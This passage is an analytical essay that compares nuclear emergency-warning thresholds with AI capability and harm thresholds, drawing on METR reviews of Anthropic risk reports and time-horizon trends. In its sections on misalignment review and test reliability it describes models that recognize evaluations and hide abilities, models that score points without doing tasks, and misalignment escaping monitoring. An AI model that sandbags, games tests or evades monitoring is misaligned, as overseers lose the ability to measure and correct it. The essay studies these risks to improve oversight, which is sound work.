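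Other analysts start from what researchers produce. Thomas Kwa, whose conclusions some others at METR dispute, tried to infer the increase in research output from the growth in Anthropic's code. The inference depends on how far coding can replace other work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and each result needs a fixed amount of coding and of everything else. Even instant coding would then at most double their output. If they now write far more than twice as much code, either they have learned to substitute code for other work or much of the new code adds little. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one contributor described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

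Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. Models scored near the maximum on most of its tests, so it judged the model's ability mainly from a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Each answer made up 6 percent of the sample. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said no, as many as 17 percent of the whole staff might disagree.

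According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated by August. The title of METR's November update describes research abilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A saturated test is like a stack monitor at the top of its scale. A nuclear plant can switch to a monitor with a higher range, but AI evaluators have to build a harder test first, while the models continue to improve.

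There is almost no way to make the second conversion, from pace of research to harm. METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the doubling threshold, but still judged the risk of catastrophe from them low. A doubled pace of research therefore did not correspond to any particular amount of expected harm, even for people who had seen the private data.

### An outside review of a harm estimate

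In its August report, Anthropic estimates the overall harm from misalignment in words rather than numbers, and bases the estimate on eight claims. Three of these are that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that Anthropic's safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had gone undetected.

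Readers can attach quite different numbers to "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely." One might take them to mean a 1 percent chance of misalignment and an 80 percent chance that the safeguards contain it, which leaves a 0.2 percent chance of uncontained misalignment. Another might choose 5 percent and 60 percent, which leaves 2 percent. Both readings seem fair, though the second gives a risk ten times as high.

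Four arguments support the claim about undetected misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the particular training these models received, and tests of the finished models. None is enough on its own to justify "very unlikely." Together they justify more confidence than any one of them, but only if they don't share a weakness. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could undermine several at once, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

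Three METR staff reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, they call their work relatively lightweight because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

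The reviewers could check only the argument behind the estimate, because there was no measured outcome to compare it with. Their review still makes the estimate a weaker basis for a warning. If the estimate of "low" depends mainly on what the models cannot yet do, it will stop being justified as they improve, and the methods might not detect the change.

METR's earlier reviews also relied on evidence from after a model's release. METR accepted the February rating for automated research because of such evidence, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted a rating of very low partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incident. A period that short can rule out only frequent incidents. Six weeks without an incident are statistically compatible with an average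 of one every two weeks, and provide very little evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in ten years.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise, examined misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. A short window makes the task easier because assessors don't have to predict what later models will do. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and training may only have taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies publish.

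### The weakest step

Each step in a projection of harm from misuse has a rough counterpart in the nuclear calculation, except one:

| Step for AI | Nuclear counterpart | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Stack monitor reading | Harder and more realistic tests |
| Gain to the user, and so the chance of success | Dose factor for the isotope mix | Larger trials with current models |
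| Number of attempts | None | Crime records for common attacks, very little for rare ones |
| Damage per success | Cancer deaths per rem | Records of past attacks, if future ones resemble them |
| Effect of defences | Whether the containment holds | Frequent checks that safeguards work |

If three inputs to a dose projection could each be wrong by a factor of three, their combined error is typically a factor of about seven. Five such inputs, one for each row above, would typically give a factor of about 12, or 243 if every error were in the same direction. For common kinds of cybercrime, a threefold error at each step may be a fair guess. For a biological attack it is almost certainly too small, because the number of attempts alone could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

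A dose projection can be as uncertain as a projection of AI harm, but mostly before a release, when staff have to make an assumption about whether the containment will hold. Once gas reaches the stack, they can measure it and correct the estimate. AI analysts always have to work as if they were at the earlier stage, because the warning is supposed to come before anyone has caused harm.

Defences against misuse are AI's closest equivalent to a reactor's containment, and their condition can be hard to know. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. If an analyst assumes that a filter stops 95 percent of dangerous requests, but the filter doesn't cover some of the traffic, the risk from that traffic is 20 times the estimate. Regular testing can reduce such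 errors.

Estimating the number of attempts is the weakest step in projecting harm from misuse, and the one that more data will improve least. A plant's announcement doesn't change where the wind carries a plume, but attackers choose whether to act depending on the defences they expect to meet. Publishing an estimate can therefore change the result, because companies may tighten their filters in response or criminals may learn that a model is useful. Last year's attacks are also an uncertain guide, because the attackers had weaker models and faced different defences.

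Nuclear planners avoid part of this problem because a projected dose assumes no protective action, so staff don't have to predict how many residents will obey an evacuation order. AI analysts could similarly project harm with defences fixed at their present level. In the first example above, the loss with AI would then be $160 million a year instead of $120 million. Analysts would not have to guess about new defences, but they would still have to predict how many attackers a better model will attract.

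Assuming constant safeguards would remove less of the uncertainty for automated research. If analysts assumed that safeguards stay the same while progress doubles in speed, they would still need to know which dangerous abilities the faster research will produce, and whether the company will spend the time it saves on safety or on the next model.

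## Which kind of threshold suits warnings about AI capability

Nobody can yet project the harm from an AI model as well as plant operators can project a dose from a measured release. Capability thresholds aren't necessarily the better choice, though, because they also rest on assumptions. The case for each kind of threshold depends on a few premises, and each can hold for reactors but fail for AI, or the reverse.

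### What a harm-based warning needs

A consequence threshold is a sound basis for a warning if four things are true:

- People agree on a level of harm that warrants action.
- Analysts can project the harm.
- The projection arrives while there is still time to act.
- Officials know roughly what the action costs.

Reactors have an agreed level of harm mainly because the EPA had the authority to choose one. California's AI law specifies a severity but no probability, and other industries offer little guidance on what the probability should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability of 1,000 deaths that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators agree more closely on the risk to a single person, which many cap at one in a million a year.

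Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries. That may not work for AI, whose benefits could be unlike those of any other industry. Shipping regulators did weigh risks against benefits, but they estimated the benefits from company revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery. Even so, a legislature could set a figure, as the EPA did, without waiting for everyone to agree.

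Projection is much harder to fix, because AI analysts have to guess how many people will attempt an attack.

Dose projections often come too late even at a nuclear plant, so the EPA wants first warnings to be based on plant conditions. This problem is worse for AI research. By the time analysts can measure harm from faster research, the capability that caused it may be many months old. To project the harm earlier, they would still have to start by measuring what the models can do.

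The EPA estimated that evacuation costs $185 a person. Nobody has a comparable figure for delaying an AI model, because the cost depends on what the model would have been used for and what competitors do in the meantime. It is easier to estimate the burden of smaller steps, such as testing or investigating a model. METR needs at least one or two weeks to run its standard tests on a model, and its investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks.

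### What a capability-based warning needs

A precursor threshold is sound if people can observe the condition, it reliably comes before the harm, and no new route to harm bypasses it.

"Reliably" could mean that the harm seldom occurs without the condition, or that the condition usually leads to the harm. The nuclear scheme needs only the first, because evacuating healthy people can be right on health grounds even if the containment holds 99 times in 100. AI capability meets the same standard fairly well. A model that can't help anyone make a weapon adds nothing to the danger from weapons, however many people want to make one. If a model can help, there may still be no harm, because the safeguards hold or nobody tries.

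For automated research, part of the link between capability and effect is now measurable. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study used a single task with a clear measure of success, so it doesn't show that research as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast.

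AI differs from a reactor most in how hard it is to observe. Operators can see at once that an electrical bus has lost power, but an evaluator has to infer a model's research ability from a sample of tasks, and the easiest tasks to score leave out much of what researchers do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review coverage, reports weaker results on two harder tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Models could therefore cross a threshold based only on coding well before they can choose a good research direction.

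Outsiders also depend on what companies let them publish, as METR found at Anthropic. A government could solve this access problem by law, but a law could not make a saturated test informative again.

New routes to harm have surprised nuclear planners too, and they added several conditions only after Fukushima. AI probably changes faster. Raman and colleagues warn that people who focus on advanced capabilities can miss the harm that current models do in combination with smaller, specialized tools. A threshold tied to a particular test can miss new routes to harm, much as a list of plant events can. A threshold defined by a result, such as "gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats", is closer to a count of lost barriers, because it applies however the model provides the help. But it is vaguer, since someone still has to decide what counts as meaningful.

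### Choosing capability thresholds by expected harm

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies use both kinds of threshold. Companies would use risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. They would use training compute only as a first filter for models that deserve closer attention.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Decide what likelihood and severity of harm is acceptable.
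2. Build a risk model, starting with a few important scenarios because nobody can list them all.
3. Use it to find the capability at which risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Make that capability the threshold for requiring those safeguards.

Suppose a regulator will accept a model that adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack. If analysts expect 20 serious attempts a year, the model may add no more than 1 in 20,000 to the chance that each succeeds. Testers would look for the level of hacking skill that adds this much. If safeguards block 90 percent of the attempts, the limit rises to 1 in 2,000, so the company could release a more capable model. If the true number of attempts is 200, both limits are ten times too lenient, but analysts can debate that number months before a decision.

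Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to use risk estimates. Companies that consider only whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, and not how likely that is, may set their thresholds too low. A common unit such as expected deaths would let a company apply the same standard to hacking and biology. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And regulators can set a limit on risk without prescribing safeguards that may soon be obsolete.

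The main argument against relying directly on risk estimates is that they are poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge each step towards a biological attack, to make it harder for a company to produce an artificially low estimate. They also propose that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto a release.

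Someone also has to define which harms count. A limit that covers more scenarios should be higher, because it covers more of the total risk. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is about the sum. The baseline also matters, because if every company measures its model against the harm it expects from competitors' models, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, because most of the people exposed to the harm are outside the company.

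The nuclear scheme already works much like this. The EPA chose the dose that warrants evacuation, engineers worked out which plant conditions could lead to such doses, and operators act on those conditions. But a dose projection above 1 rem is enough for a General Emergency even if no other threshold has been met, whereas Koessler and colleagues would not treat an AI risk estimate as sufficient on its own. This seems right as long as nobody can check the estimate against a measurement.

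The proposal by Koessler and colleagues has held up fairly well. The EU's code of practice comes close to it, requiring tiers based on capability and letting companies add estimates of risk. Raman and colleagues say the proposal defines thresholds mainly by risk, which overlooks its advice to base most decisions on capability. The two papers are closer than that description suggests. Raman and colleagues also want estimates of likelihood and severity, together with safety margins, and they argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They add that a capability threshold may contain an unstated judgment about acceptable risk. Writing down the risk threshold first would make that judgment explicit.

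Koessler and colleagues preferred capability thresholds partly because they considered the results of capability tests "significantly less uncertain" than risk estimates. That premise looks weaker than it did in 2024. It probably still holds for biological attacks, but measurements of research ability have become much less certain as models have reached the top of the tests' scoring range.

### Warning tiers for automated AI research

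METR's time horizon is the most obvious candidate for a capability scale with numerical tiers. It is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

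If the doubling time is T, models pass a fraction f of any chosen horizon this long before they reach the full value:

Lead time = T × log₂(1/f)

A tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings, so models pass the 10 percent tier about 12 months before the full value, and the 1 percent tier about 24 months before. Suppose a government decides that a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would mean that AI can do most AI research unaided. Starting from 27 hours on 20 November 2026, the trend gives these dates:

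| Tier | Time horizon | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 20 hours | October 2026 |
| 10 percent | 200 hours | October 2027 |
| Full value | 2,000 hours | October 2028 |

Time horizons have grown fairly steadily for years, so tenfold tiers suit them better than they suit radioactive releases, which can jump. But the pace of growth has changed. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the 10 percent tier would have given 23 months of warning instead of 12.

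AI that speeds up research could shorten the warning time further, especially as models approach the full value. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, starting at 3.6 months when models pass the 1 percent tier, they would reach the 10 percent tier after 10.6 months and the full value only 7.5 months later.

The interval between tiers is still easier to estimate than the date of crossing one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the 12-month lead would stay between about 11 and 13 months. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the crossing date by more than four months. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had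 left out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

Long tasks are the main difficulty. As of January 2026, METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, so the interval is wider than a tenfold tier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels results above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. The November report uses harder tasks, but a 200-hour tier would need much longer ones, and METR would have to pay people to spend weeks on each task to time it.

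Success on tests may also be a poor guide to success at work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares test-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the test-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. At the November doubling rate, a 33-fold gap equals 18 months of progress. Naam also considers objections, including that some of the real tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even if the true gap is much smaller, a government would need to decide whether its tiers refer to performance on tests or at work.

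The choice of 2,000 hours matters more than any of these errors. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point where a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. If such an AI arrived at the end of June 2027, the trend would put the time horizon at about 110 hours. Models would not yet have reached the 10 percent tier, and the top-level warning would come 15 months late. A government that believed this forecast should set the full value near 110 hours, in which case models passed the 10 percent tier in mid-2026.

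### A tenth of the capability is not a tenth of the harm

Under the EPA's linear model, a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the cancer risk. No similar rule relates an AI model's time horizon to harm, so there is no basis for assuming that 10 percent of the horizon means 10 percent of the risk.

Part of the problem is the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one more point on a benchmark doesn't always represent the same amount of extra ability, unlike one more degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of extra heat. Time horizons have this problem too, even though they are measured in real units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore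 much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold steps. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose more evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take.

Even on an even scale, the chance of completing a dangerous project need not fall in step with the horizon. METR fits a curve of this general form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At the full value, h equals t and P is 50 percent. At the 10 percent tier, t/h is 10, and P depends on b:

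| b | Chance of success at the 10 percent tier | Share of the chance at the full value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 percent | 48 percent |
| 1 | 9 percent | 18 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | 2 percent |

Repeated attempts also change the result. With b at 2, someone who could make 50 independent attempts and recognize a success would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, though. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed on another third, so repetition helps with only some tasks.

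For automated research, more steps separate capability from harm. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better models. Recently a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour, and progress roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power for experiments. Davidson takes this as evidence against the view that computing power tightly limits research, but thinks it could still become a limit later. The same gain in capability might therefore speed up research a great deal at one stage and very little at another. The harm from a given speed-up can also vary widely, depending on what the researchers build.

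The tiers are still useful because they indicate roughly how long a government has before models reach a chosen ability. A government can use that information without knowing what fraction of the eventual harm is already possible.

### Where the comparison with a reactor breaks down

A radioactive plume weakens as it travels, so US nuclear regulators can limit their safety goal for society to people within 50 miles of a plant. An AI model can do as much damage on another continent as it can nearby, and a copy is as capable as the original. Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may need to cover the whole world.

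A consequence threshold that copies the site boundary has a serious problem, because AI has no fixed place at which to calculate the harm. This matters less for a capability threshold, which doesn't refer to a place. Other boundaries concern control instead of distance, such as when a company starts using a model internally, gives customers access, or has the model stolen. Each step exposes more people or removes a safeguard, so each could have its own threshold. For automated research, the start of internal use matters most, because a model can speed up its developer's work before anyone outside has used it.

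A capability test is informative only if the model tries. A model that recognizes a test might hide an ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Raman and colleagues devote one of their three case studies to models that deceive evaluators. METR also has to guard against models that score points without doing the task. Its staff search for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people review those runs before the results count.

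If a model showed half its true horizon, evaluators would report each tier one doubling, or 3.6 months, late. If it showed only a tenth, they would report each tier 12 months late, and the 10 percent tier would give no warning.

Testers can partly compensate for models that hold back by giving successes more weight than failures. Success proves that a model has an ability, while failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Automated research also leaves traces that are harder to hide than a test score. A model can't speed up its developer's research while holding back at work, and any speedup changes the rate of progress, which investigators can measure without testing the model. No such check exists for biological weapons, where the first unmistakable evidence could be an attack. A better guide for that risk is the nuclear rule that makes the loss of instruments a reason to declare an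 Alert. A government could similarly raise the warning level when evaluators find that a model recognizes their tests and they can't correct for it.

A threshold for damage from a single incident can miss harm from many small uses. If criminals used a model in 1,000 attacks that each cost $5 million, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come near California's threshold of $1 billion for one incident. Raman and colleagues think the most probable serious harms are gradual ones of this kind, such as discrimination by systems that many institutions adopt.

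The nuclear guide can also miss a large total harm made up of small individual risks. If an accident gave a million people 0.9 rem each, the EPA's coefficient implies 270 fatal cancers, but the projected dose would normally be too low to call for evacuation. The EPA bases the guide on the dose to an individual because each person bears the risk of the evacuation as well as its benefit. Other rules, such as the annual limit on public dose, deal with small exposures that add up.

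AI could have a similar division of labour, with emergency warnings for sudden harm and ordinary regulation for gradual harm. Someone would have to add up the gradual harm, which favours consequence thresholds, because a regulator can total the losses from thousands of incidents, while a test of one model's ability does not measure how many people misuse it. Koessler and colleagues suggest an accounting period of 12 months, which fits companies' planning, but note that it would miss a weapons project that takes several years.

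People can evacuate to escape a radioactive plume, but they have no equivalent way to escape faster AI research, so it is unclear what the public would do with a warning. A warning could still help responders, who are the main audience for the lower nuclear emergency classes. For AI, these could include regulators, testers, security agencies, and operators of hospitals and power grids.

The highest tier is the harder problem because the likely response is to stop or delay a model, which could be very expensive. To use invented figures, an outside assessment that costs $5 million is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a $1 billion loss by half a percentage point. A $2 billion delay could never be worthwhile to prevent that loss, but it would be if it reduced the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Officials could disagree about such a delay even if they agreed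 on every test result. Less expensive measures need less justification, as sheltering does compared with evacuation, so a government could attach inspections and extra testing to its lower tiers now, before it has settled what would justify a halt.

### What a government scheme could take from each

A government could start by stating publicly what harm it wants to prevent, including its severity and probability. Companies or an independent body could then propose the capabilities that would create that much risk, and a regulator could approve them, as the NRC endorses the industry's template. Declarations would depend mainly on capability, but people could use the published figure to argue that a threshold was too strict or too lax.

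The spacing of the tiers should follow from how long the responses take. If a response needs a lead time of L months, the tier belongs at this fraction of the full value:

f = 2^(−L/T)

For a response that takes six months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, f is 31 percent. Dividing by 2.3 to allow for the systematic error in measured horizons lowers it to 14 percent. If progress might double in speed before the response is complete, the tier should be set at about 4 percent. There is no particular reason to space the tiers tenfold apart. Regulators would need to recalculate the tiers whenever the doubling time changed. They would also need to measure companies' unreleased models, because warnings based on public models would come late.

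One number is not enough for such a decision. A regulator could combine time horizons with trials of how much a model speeds up researchers, the share of research inside companies that AI does, and the overall pace of progress. The highest tier reached by any measure would apply, as the highest class does at a nuclear plant. This would catch more real cases but also produce more false alarms, which is acceptable at the lower tiers, where the response is an inspection. Before ordering a halt, the regulator could require agreement between two measures or an outside review.

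Consequence thresholds would have a smaller but separate role. Observed harm above the published figure should raise the warning level whatever the tests show, because the harm may have happened in a way nobody thought to test. A low projection of harm should not lower the level, since the projection depends on a guess about how many people will try to misuse the model.

A regulator can't assign a warning tier unless it can see the evidence. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of internal data that OpenAI has released. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is a reason to limit publication, but a regulator could still read the evidence in confidence and announce only the tier.
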